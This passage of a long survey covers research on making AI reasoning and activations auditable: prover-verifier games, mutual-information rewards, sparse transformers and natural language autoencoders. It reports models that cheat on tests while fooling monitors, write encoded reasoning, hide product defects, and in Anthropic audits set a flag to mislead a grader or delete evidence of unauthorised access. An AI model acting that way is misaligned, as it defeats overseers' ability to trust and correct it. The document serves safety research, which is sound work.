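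Experiments with concept bottlenecks support her on one task but not on another. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck lost no accuracy at grading knees, where its ten variables determine the grade, but it lost some at identifying birds, where the attributes left out features that help tell species apart. Her argument therefore seems to hold where people know what determines the answer and can measure it. A lender may be in that position, but nobody can list the features that determine the next word of an arbitrary text. For language models, researchers have had to measure the loss in performance separately for each method.

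### Training a strong model to convince a weak one

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems without trying to keep its solutions readable, rewarding it only for correct answers. The solutions became longer because the model solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right.

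In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a highly trained model as on solutions from less trained models. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the highly trained model could not solve reliably, which is where a check would be most useful.

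To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game between a strong model, the prover, and a verifier trained with about a thousandth of the computing power. In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using a known answer for every problem. The prover then trains against this verifier in two roles, assigned by its prompt. Both roles earn rewards for solutions that the verifier rates highly, but the helpful prover's solutions must be correct and the sneaky prover's must be incorrect. The sneaky prover's successes go into the next verifier's training data, so a trick that worked in one round tends to fail in the next.

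The reward that worked best depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the other solutions in the same batch:

reward = V′ if V′ is positive and the solution suits the role

reward = −V′ if V′ is positive and the solution doesn't suit the role

reward = −1 if V′ is zero or negative

A correct solution that scores 1.5 above average earns 1.5 points in the helpful role and loses 1.5 in the sneaky role. A correct solution that the verifier rates as unconvincing loses 1 point even in the helpful role, so the prover isn't rewarded for correctness alone.

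In one problem, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3, so the father is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover calculated Shawna's age correctly and then wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. By the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of by 3, and the later steps followed correctly from that mistake to the answer 75. A reader can find the second mistake only by going back to the question. Contractors also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors over the rounds, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result came from a pilot study with design flaws.

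The helpful prover's solutions became easier to check during training. By the end, contractors judged them as accurately as they had judged the model's solutions before training, and the prover solved many more problems. But its accuracy rose only about half as much as it did with training for correct answers alone, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for training for correct answers alone.

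The result also depended on the size of the verifier. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and produced a weak prover that was hard to read. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool over the rounds, and the prover became accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. They also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, without giving it roles, and found no clear change in how well people could judge its solutions. That finding comes from another flawed pilot study, but it would make sense if the text became easier for people to check only when the verifier had to learn to resist deliberate errors.

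Text that a reader can check may not be faithful to the prover's reasoning. The game rewards solutions that let a reader tell right answers from wrong ones, and Kirchner and colleagues say that this ignores how the prover reached its answer. The training also needs a known answer to every problem, and they tried it on only one kind of problem, which was fairly easy.

### Separating the solution from the proof

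Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their model lost more accuracy than necessary because it had to use the same text to work out the answer and to show the reader that it was right. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to rewrite the result. Kim and Lee tried this with small models. They trained a solver only for correct answers, froze it, and then trained a translator to turn each solution into one that a small verifier could check. The translator loses reward if it changes the solver's final answer or makes a wrong answer especially convincing.

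| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. The comparison with the ordinary game probably exaggerates the benefit, because that game's prover had to write its proof without reasoning first, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could have been another main cause of its low score. They didn't test whether people could check the translations more easily, though they observed that the text became shorter and more structured.

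Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends in the same answer as the original. An auditor needs more than that, because a translator could replace a bad argument with a good one that reaches the same conclusion. Rudin's objection to explaining a complicated model with a second one applies here. The method gives readers something they can check but doesn't change the solver's own reasoning. That is enough to check whether a sum is right, but not to find out why a bank refused a loan.

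### A reward for staying in one language

*Open weight training practices and implications for CoT*, a review of how developers train openly available models, calls it a "happy accident" that models still reason mostly in a form people understand. When DeepSeek trained R1, though, it rewarded the model for the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. If the target was English and 20 of 100 words were Chinese, this reward would be 0.8, which DeepSeek added to the reward for correct answers.

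DeepSeek tested the reward by training a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, with the reward and again without it. The model trained without the reward mixed languages more and more as training went on, while the one trained with it kept to one language throughout, did about as well on mathematics, and did slightly worse on programming. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people found the result easier to read.

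This reward is a simple way to remove one obstacle to reading, since a program can count the words and no person or monitor has to judge the text. Although it rewards the text of the chain of thought, it probably causes little obfuscation, because a model can describe a plan to cheat as easily in English as in a mixture of English and Chinese. For the same reason, it does little to make the text informative. A chain of thought made of random English words would get the maximum language reward, as would an English one that left out everything an auditor wanted to know.

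### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Usman Anwar, Tim Bakker and colleagues tried to directly reward the mutual information between a chain of thought and the output that follows. Here, mutual information is how much reading the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt. They introduced the method in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* in February 2026 and extended it in *Monitorability Is Trainable* in October.

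For each prompt x, the model writes n responses, each with a chain of thought z and an output o. A program then calculates how probable each output is after its own chain of thought, and how probable it is on average after all n of them. The reward for response i is

r = (1 / length of oᵢ) × [log p(oᵢ given x, zᵢ) − log(average over k of p(oᵢ given x, zₖ))]

Suppose the bank's model generates four chains of thought for the same application. Three list reasons to approve it and one lists reasons to refuse. The model writes "refuse" with probability 0.9 after the chain that lists reasons to refuse, and with probability 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.3, so the reward for the refusal is log(0.9 / 0.3), or about 1.1, if the output is a single token. If every chain of thought instead contained only a statement that the model will weigh the application carefully, the probability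 of "refuse" would be the same after all four, and the reward would be log 1, which is 0.

All of these probabilities come from the model being trained, so the method needs no monitor and no labels for bad outputs. A penalty based on a monitor's verdict gives the model something specific to evade, and the coding model of Baker and colleagues learned to evade it, but the mutual-information reward creates no such target. The reward also adds little work, because common RL methods already sample several responses to each prompt.

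The reward doesn't guarantee that the text will contain what an auditor needs. If Y is a property of the output, such as whether a piece of code cheats, then

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The method rewards the left side. An auditor looking for cheating needs the first term on the right, which measures the information the chain of thought gives about Y. The second term measures the other information it gives about the output. This term could grow without the first if, for example, the chain of thought included the model's variable names but not its intention to cheat.

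In practice, the two tended to rise together. In one of the February experiments, a model had to write code that would face three tests, and it could see only two of them. The researchers rewarded it for passing the visible tests and for persuading a monitor that it wasn't cheating. It learned to cheat while writing reasoning that fooled the monitor. When they added the mutual-information reward, the cheating disappeared during training, and coverage rose from 1.67 to 2.60 on Emmons and colleagues' scale from 0 to 4. Legibility was close to 4 with or without that reward, so a developer who measured only legibility would have missed the deception.

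To test whether a model would exploit the reward if it knew how, the researchers also trained GPT-OSS-120B on science questions with prompts that described what the evaluator wanted. With one of these prompts, 55% of the chains of thought contained the answer at least twice, compared with 4% with an ordinary prompt. A language model classified only about 1% of responses as deliberate attempts to exploit the reward. The same runs give conflicting evidence about whether training for mutual information lowers accuracy. With the ordinary prompt, the model trained for mutual information answered 81.6% of questions correctly, compared with 91.4% for one trained for correct answers. With a prompt that explained the reward in detail, the two scored 90.0% and 89.8%.

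Encoded reasoning is a more serious weakness. The reward uses the model's own probabilities, so it can be high for any text that the model understands, even if nobody else does. To test this, the researchers rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for solving simple equations while convincing a monitor that it would get them wrong. Without the mutual-information reward, the model left steps out of its reasoning and its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 60%. They then ran the training five times with the reward added. In one run, the model gave up on deceiving the monitor. In three, it partly succeeded, for example by writing mistakes that it ignored when it gave its answer. In the fifth, it wrote text that the monitor couldn't decode and achieved the highest mutual information, but it could no longer solve the equations. A more capable model might be able to write such text and still solve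 them.

### Repairing three degraded models

The October paper uses the method as a separate stage after ordinary training, with no reward for the task. It makes two changes. The first is to concentrate on the 75% of responses whose reasoning is least informative, so that the model can't raise its average by improving chains of thought that were already clear. The second is a limit on how far the model may change what it does after a given chain of thought:

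maximise the average r of the least informative 75%, subject to D(new model, original model) ≤ ε

D compares the probabilities that the two models assign to outputs after the same prompt and chain of thought. If the bank's model started writing "refuse" in its notes and then approving the loan, D would rise, because the original model would have refused after those notes. The limit on D therefore restricts private codes, provided that the original model used words in their ordinary sense. The model can still write different notes and so reach a different decision.

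The researchers tested this on three models they had first made harder to monitor. They trained one, GPT-OSS-120B, to reason briefly, which reduced its monitorability score on science questions from 3.79 to 3.48. The repair stage recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the savings. The model's performance on two other test sets stayed the same or improved.

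The second model had learned to cheat on coding tasks while deceiving a monitor. The third was a customer-support model that had learned from synthetic documents to hide product defects without mentioning this in its reasoning. The table shows both models before and after the repair, with and without the limit on D.

| | Before | Repaired, no limit | Repaired, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: answers that cheat | 86.3% | 10.7% | 26.6% |
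| Coding: correct answers | 11.2% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
| Coding: cheating that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| Coding: other answers that it flags wrongly | 2.9% | 20.1% | 3.9% |
| Support: responses that deny a real defect | 55.6% | 0% | 24.5% |
| Support: denials that the monitor catches | 39.5% | none to catch | 93.1% |

With the limit, the monitor still missed most of the coding model's remaining cheating, but the model cheated so much less that undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all answers to about 17%. The last two columns don't show that the coding model also failed the visible tests more often. Before the repair, only 2.5% of its answers failed them, because cheating let it pass nearly everything. Afterwards, about 25% failed with the limit and about 69% without it. The limit was clearly worth having for the coding model, but not obviously for the support model,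 which stopped denying defects altogether without the limit.

Much of the improvement came from the model behaving better rather than describing its bad behaviour more frankly. When the researchers swapped chains of thought between the original and repaired versions of the coding model, they found that the repaired version solved more problems mainly because it wrote reasoning that the original would also have turned into correct code. This helps the developer, but it makes the method harder to judge as an auditing tool, because fewer cases of bad behaviour remain in which to test whether the model's reasoning would reveal it.

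The method helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models that had not been degraded. On one set of harmful requests, the better of two monitors improved from 64% to 75%, where guessing would give 50%. But on a test of ethical judgements, the average chain of thought grew from 33 sentences to 61, while the share of chains containing at least one passage that measurably affected the answer rose from 15% to 18%, well within the margin of error. The longer text costs more to generate, and a human reader would have to search all of it for the part that mattered.

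The damage in all three models was artificial, and the researchers have not shown that the method works on problems that arise in ordinary training, as GPT-6 Astra's did, or that its benefits survive later training. A repair that taught a model to write whatever a reader wanted to see would be worse than no repair, but the researchers found that the method did not meaningfully increase the compressed model's CoT controllability after they accounted for length.

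### A smaller model that reasons for longer

A developer can also leave the training alone and choose a different model. In December 2025, *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's test suite, examined how a model's size affects what it writes. Guan, Wang and colleagues trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied a hundredfold, then trained them all with RL on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. They ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort to compare a large model that wrote little with a small one that wrote more and performed equally well.

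At a given level of performance, the smaller model was generally easier to monitor. OpenAI had expected something like this because a larger model can do more of its reasoning in activations. The result wasn't certain, though, because a small model might use its chain of thought badly.

Keeping a representation readable takes more computing power each time the model runs. The computation needed to produce a token is roughly proportional to the number of weights the model uses. Suppose a model with 100 billion weights solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, and one with 20 billion needs 8,000. The smaller model does a fifth of the computation per token but writes eight times as many tokens, so it uses 1.6 times as much computation in total. It may also take longer to answer. The developer could instead use the extra computation to let the large model reason for longer, which would give slightly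 better results but less monitorable reasoning. OpenAI calls this difference a monitorability tax, and suggests that developers may have to accept it in high-stakes uses.

OpenAI trained each model only once, and its medium-sized one didn't fit the pattern well, so the size of the effect is uncertain. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports that letting a model write longer text during training may reduce the gain in monitorability, even when performance improves. Extra length may therefore help more when a developer asks for it from a finished model than when training encourages it.

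The trade also works only when a developer would otherwise run a large model at low effort. A company that already runs its largest model at the highest effort has no smaller model that can match it, and auditors worry most about the most capable systems. But the trade may be quite practical for a bank that assesses loan applications, since that task is well within what current models can do.

### Networks with most of their weights removed

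Even when a model writes out longer reasoning, people still can't read the computation between tokens. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), tried to make that computation simple enough to follow. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly every unit connects to many others. A single unit usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so people can't say what it stands for. The team trained transformers in which almost all of these connections had a weight of zero.

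After each training step, a program sets all but the largest weights in a matrix to zero. It gradually keeps fewer weights, until about 1 in 1,000 remain in the sparsest models. Each unit can then read from and write to only a few others, which favors keeping a concept in one place instead of spreading it over many units.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units, which they call a circuit, that could still do the task when every other unit was frozen at its average value. Passing this test meant the circuit was sufficient. Removing the circuit and keeping the rest of the network severely damaged performance, so the circuit was also necessary. An auditor can rarely show that a chain of thought is both sufficient and necessary.

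One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 units and 9 connections, all shown in the diagram. In the first layer, one unit responds to any opening quotation mark and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. A later layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but the same two in 40 tokens give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close long nested lists wrongly, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.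 Correctly predicting an error they had not seen before is strong evidence that the researchers understood the circuit.

Gao and colleagues measured interpretability by how small a model's circuits were. Circuits in their sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. When they kept the total number of weights the same and set more of them to zero, the circuits shrank but the model predicted text less well. When they made the network larger and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the circuits shrank and the model predicted text better. A larger sparse network can therefore avoid the tradeoff between small circuits and accurate prediction, at least at the sizes they tested.

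Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Today's hardware is built to multiply full matrices, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones. They had difficulty keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while the largest language models have many billions of weights. They explained three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. In harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions.

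*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one by one, far more than in dense models. This may reduce the labour, since software could examine weights in bulk, but it doesn't reduce the computation.

Gao and colleagues see two less expensive uses of sparse models. One is to study small sparse models for patterns that also occur in large dense ones, as the bracket mistake did. The other is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with small layers called bridges that convert one model's activations into the other's. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's unit for quotation mark type and carried the change across a bridge, which made the dense model much more likely to write the other kind of mark. A similar change on a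 second task had a weaker effect. A company might eventually use this method to examine one important behaviour, such as deception, without rebuilding its whole model.

### Whether the argument extends to large language models

Rudin argued that when many accurate models exist, a simple and accurate one probably does too. The sparse transformers are some evidence that this is true of language models, since enlarging the network improved both simplicity and accuracy. But even if such a model exists, a developer has to find it and pay to run it. The simple rules for the court records cost almost nothing to use, but a readable language model would cost hundreds of times as much to run as an ordinary one of the same accuracy, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between readability and accuracy.

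Steerling-8B, the language model with 33,000 named concepts, is a partial counterexample because its concept layer reduced performance only a little, but that layer covers only the last step before each word. So far, methods that make more of the computation readable have lost more performance. Some of what large models do may also have no simple version. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

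Her argument is still useful when an organisation is deciding whether it needs a large model. The bank could use a language model only to read each file and fill in the four values for debt, employment, repayment and collateral, then apply a short published rule to them. The language model would remain hard to interpret, but an auditor could compare its four values with the file, and the rule would need no explanation. The bank would have to round the values coarsely so that the employment score couldn't also encode the postcode, and it would lose whatever else in the file helped to predict default. It can measure that loss on past loans before it decides.

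## Can readable text be recovered from a model's activations?

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) converts a model's activations into text without changing the model. The bank could keep its existing software, and an auditor could pick the point just before the model writes "refuse" and read a few lines about its internal state at that point. Those lines help her only if they are accurate.

### Training a pair of models to describe activations

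Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the model they want to examine. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt to describe an activation, which here means the whole list of numbers that one layer produces for one token. The researchers insert the activation into the prompt in place of the numbers that would normally represent a word. The verbaliser then writes four or five short snippets of text. The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the snippets, without the original text, and outputs a list of numbers of the same length as the activation.

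Training reduces the squared distance between the two lists, ‖h − AR(z)‖², where h is the activation, z the description and AR(z) the reconstructor's output. Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average error when always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.5 and the reconstructor gives 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

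A fresh copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, which is another reason to train the pair on ordinary summaries first. To make the summaries, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 describe the features a language model would most need to predict what came next. The verbaliser learned to write these descriptions from the activations at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the descriptions. This warm start alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

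Training then continues with RL. The verbaliser gets higher rewards for descriptions that lead to smaller errors, while training updates the reconstructor's weights to make better use of the descriptions it receives. The NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8.

The description is therefore another readable representation trained for performance. The verbaliser is rewarded for how much its words help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true or useful to an auditor. Suppose the activation in the bank's model mostly reflects the kind of document it is reading and the last word it read, and only slightly the applicant's postcode. A verbaliser with room for 150 tokens will get a higher reward for naming the kind of document and quoting the last word than for mentioning the postcode, even if the postcode decided the case.

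Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successfully reconstructing an activation from its description shows only that the description identifies the activation. A shelf mark similarly identifies a library book without describing its contents.

### Private codes and false descriptions

In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the FVE rose. To look for a subtler hidden code in the finished NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. They still think a hidden code would probably emerge with enough training.

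The draft *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports a similar result for one released NLA. Having another model reword the descriptions did only 2.1% as much damage as replacing each one with the description of a different activation.

These tests can detect a code that depends on exact wording, but they could miss one that uses ordinary words with the wrong meanings, as the translation network did with "punk". A paraphrase of a false statement is usually false in the same way, so the reconstructor could still use it.

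*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows how far descriptions can depart from the truth. The researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They gave one the usual warm start, and for the other's warm start they told Claude to make every statement false. Another Claude model then judged the descriptions' claims against the original texts, with partial credit allowed.

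| Warm start | FVE before RL | FVE after RL | Claims judged true before RL | Claims judged true after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descriptions | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that began with false descriptions reconstructed activations almost as well as the ordinary NLA, though nearly everything it wrote was false. RL also made the ordinary NLA less truthful. In a separate run, the researchers ended every warm-start description with a call to destroy Carthage. RL removed this sentence in fewer than 100 steps because it took up space without giving the reconstructor any information about the activation. Training therefore removes uninformative text, but it may keep false statements that help with reconstruction.

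The researchers offer two explanations for the false descriptions' success. The false claims may have added little to the reconstruction, since the descriptions usually quoted the last token correctly and an NLA trained only on the paragraph about that token reached an FVE of 0.67. Alternatively, the false claims may have varied with the text in a pattern that the reconstructor learned, which would make them something like a private code between the pair, written in fluent English.

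The experiment used a small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 made true claims considerably more often, although its FVE was lower, at 0.61. The same researchers report that 64% of its claims about a text's theme were true, 28% of those about named people or things, and 24% of those about details.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for their themes and put more trust in claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, which are more often true. They also deleted claims one at a time. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show reliably whether an individual claim was true. These findings all concern claims about the text, and a claim about what the model believes cannot be checked against the text in the same way.

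Denamganaï tested whether an NLA's reconstructor could pick out a true description when the alternatives were close. It ranked the NLA's own description above descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed only by one false claim, it ranked the original higher 60.2% of the time. The standard error over these 35 comparisons was 6.7 percentage points, so the result is hard to distinguish from guessing. The reconstructor had an advantage over a human reader because the test compared its output with the real activation. However, Denamganaï treated the NLA's own descriptions as true, and some may have contained other errors.

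### Tests based on auditing

An NLA could make many false claims and still help an auditor find what she is looking for. Bazzani and Mossing built three kinds of test to measure this in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), using the model Qwen3-8B.

The first looks for latent knowledge, which is information the model has but cannot report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen for the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing an essay in English. They worded each question in 32 ways and gave Qwen either the text or NLA descriptions of a few activations from the text. For almost every wording, Qwen answered more accurately from the descriptions. The NLA evidently recovered information that Qwen could not report from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the text, was much more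 accurate than Qwen, so an auditor with a stronger model might not need the NLA for this purpose.

The second test concerns hints. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. Some of its wrong answers disappeared when the researchers removed the final square, which meant the hint had caused them, while others stayed the same. The researchers took 438 cases of each kind and had Opus judge whether the hint had influenced Qwen, based on an NLA description of the activation at the last square. This is harder than identifying what the square meant, because the judge has to work out what Qwen would have done without the hint.

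For the third test, Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken or information was missing. They kept the cases in which Qwen made up a result without admitting it, then checked whether the descriptions of those passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". The same check flagged only about 1% of descriptions of honest passages. Scores varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use this test to compare versions of the NLA.

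The researchers also added several simpler tests. In one, the NLA had to reveal a word that a model had learned to keep secret. In another, it had to describe the method behind a mathematics answer that Qwen gave without any written reasoning. A third test measured the accuracy of claims about the text, and a fourth checked whether the NLA noticed a concept they had added to the activations.

### Changing what the verbaliser receives

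The standard NLA for Qwen reads the activation from one layer at one token. Bazzani and Mossing found that for six of the secret words, it did better when they gave it an activation from an earlier layer, even though it had trained only on layer 24. They therefore gave the verbaliser the activations from 28 layers and a learned weighted average of the activations at earlier tokens. The reconstructor still had to rebuild only the layer 24 activation.

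They also added 50 training steps in which Opus compared each description with the preceding text and with several possible continuations, and scored its accuracy from 1 to 9. If s is this score, the reward becomes

reward = −(reconstruction error) + β × (s − 5)/4

A score of 9 adds β to the reward and a score of 1 subtracts it. The researchers set β so that the accuracy term accounted for about half of the variation in the reward.

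The combined changes improved most scores. Claims about the text became much more accurate during the last 50 steps, and the main decline was that the NLA detected artificially added concepts less often. Neither the hint test nor the author-age test improved. The judge neither rewarded nor penalized claims it couldn't check, including claims about the model's inner state. The gain in accuracy therefore isn't direct evidence that the NLA's claims about the model itself, which matter more to an auditor, became more accurate.

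Bazzani and Mossing had first tried penalising false claims throughout training. This reduced errors, but mainly by making the descriptions vaguer. One text announced an event run by a Korean language programme and mentioned gift cards for Cornell. The standard NLA placed the event at both UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The supervised NLA called it an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation". That is true, but an auditor could have learned it by glancing at the text. The verbaliser avoided the penalty by leaving things out, as the coding model did when it stopped writing about its cheating. Applying the supervision only at the end limited this effect, and the vagueness score rose from 3.2 just before supervision began to 3.6.

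Another variant shows how an NLA can reconstruct activations without interpreting them. When the verbaliser received activations from 12 consecutive tokens, its longest verbatim quotation from the text averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text reached an FVE of 0.64, while the full NLA reached about 0.8. An NLA can therefore achieve much of a good reconstruction by repeating words the auditor already has. The variant's scores on the auditing tests were mostly no worse, so Bazzani and Mossing don't consider this a major problem yet.

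### Better reconstruction, worse descriptions

Bazzani and Mossing tracked the test scores through 500 steps of RL, averaging over four versions of the NLA with three training runs each. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, the scores for identifying a book's period and for describing the method behind a mathematics answer fell, even though reconstruction kept improving.

They suspect that details useful to an auditor contribute little to reconstruction, so the verbaliser gradually replaces them with others that contribute more. The method behind an answer might be only a small part of the activation just before Qwen gives it. Early in training, learning to read the activation improves both reconstruction and the auditing scores. Later, mentioning the method can lower the verbaliser's reward because it takes up limited space. In the small models trained only for correct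 answers, monitorability likewise rose early and then levelled off or fell.

The hint and author-age scores stayed flat after step 100, and the new recipe did not change them, possibly because the activations contain little more of that information. Author age was also harder for Opus to infer from text than the other two attributes. The scores for secret words and added concepts kept rising for most of the training, so longer training may raise them further. A developer who used only the FVE to decide when to stop training would miss these differences.

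### Audits of Claude

Anthropic has used NLAs when examining its models before release. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that in one such conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian well before Claude wrote any, and before the user mentioned vodka. This led them to suspect the training data, where they found English translations of prompts paired with answers still in the original language. The researchers found the faulty data themselves, so the finding doesn't depend on whether the descriptions were accurate.

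During an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro in a task that prohibited macros, then set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, though the model had written nothing about this. Bazzani and Mossing recount two more cases. An early version of Mythos Preview gained access it wasn't meant to have and then deleted the evidence, and the descriptions characterised the deletion as an attempt to avoid detection. During the training of Opus 4.8, NLAs revealed apparent reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output had mentioned.

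The most systematic use of these descriptions has been to detect whether Claude suspects that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues flagged a response from Opus 4.6 if the description of the activations at any of 50 random tokens mentioned a test. In ordinary coding sessions, they flagged 2 of 50, both conversations about designing tests. In 10 of 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5% of responses, and in 7 of those 10 Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate fell or stayed the same when they made the test prompts more realistic, and rose when they altered the activations to make Claude more suspicious.

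However, the measure can miss suspicion that Claude states openly. In a test of whether Claude would use blackmail, the descriptions revealed suspicion less often than Claude's own text did, apparently because few of the 50 tokens fell near the relevant passage. Šekrst and Geld add that an internal state tracking artificial wording or formatting would respond to the same manipulations. The experiments show that something in the activations distinguishes tests from real use, but they do not show that it is a belief about being tested.

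Editing a description gives more direct evidence that it relates to what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description from the couplet example, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude switched to the new rhyme about half the time. They also tried a prompt in which the user asked for an odd number but even numbers earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made Claude choose odd numbers much more often.

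In a controlled test, AI agents had to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. Researchers had trained that version to exploit 47 supposed biases of the models that score responses, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and to hide that it was doing so. Agents with an NLA could discover this motive without access to the training data, which agents with earlier tools could not reliably do. But the NLA began as a copy of the altered model, and its descriptions revealed the motive only at an earlier layer. At a later layer, they mentioned particular biases but not the idea that connected them.

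### The cost of reading a long transcript

An NLA uses roughly 500 tokens to describe each activation, so describing the activation at every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical for anything much longer. Someone investigating a long incident, such as the attack on Hugging Face, would have to choose a small sample of activations to describe.

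Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of descriptions needed by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens. With windows of 64 tokens, a 10,000-token transcript needs only about 157 descriptions. Averaging worked well for fabrication, which affected the activations throughout the invented passage, and scores rose until the window became longer than that passage. It worked badly for secret words, which appeared mostly at the start of the response and were diluted by averaging. Training the NLA on averaged activations recovered some of the loss, but an auditor still has to guess how widely the evidence is spread before choosing a window length.

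Training an NLA also takes a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, the RL stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. A developer may not have to repeat the training for every version of a model, since *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA loses little FVE when used on lightly retrained versions.

### Asking questions about an activation

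An auditor who knows what she is looking for may prefer to ask about it directly rather than search pages of descriptions. She can use an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, such as whether the model under study thinks it is being tested. But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles, slightly rewording a question shifted the oracles' scores by up to 10%. An oracle may also build a false answer from the question, such as a plausible "yes" when asked whether the bank's model was thinking about the applicant's postcode. It is better evidence if an NLA mentions the postcode unprompted, though it may never do so.

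New methods for examining models are appearing quickly. Neuronpedia (2026), a website that hosts interpretability tools, introduced the "J-space" and a tool called the Jacobian lens in July, and an improved lens in October.

### Comparing the descriptions with the transcript

An auditor normally has the model's transcript as well as its activations. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that read activations add anything to what she can learn from the transcript about why a model behaved as it did. Several of the researchers had helped develop NLAs.

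Their software looked for odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts, then changed parts of the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was wrong in 26 of 30 attempts about the range of numbers that a function called randomNum(max, min) would return. When the software renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names had caused it.

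Another AI model then read each original transcript and estimated the probability that a given change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. Some versions of this predictor could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into a few features from a learned dictionary. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for 1,294 predictions about Gemma. This area is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a change that altered the behaviour than to one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

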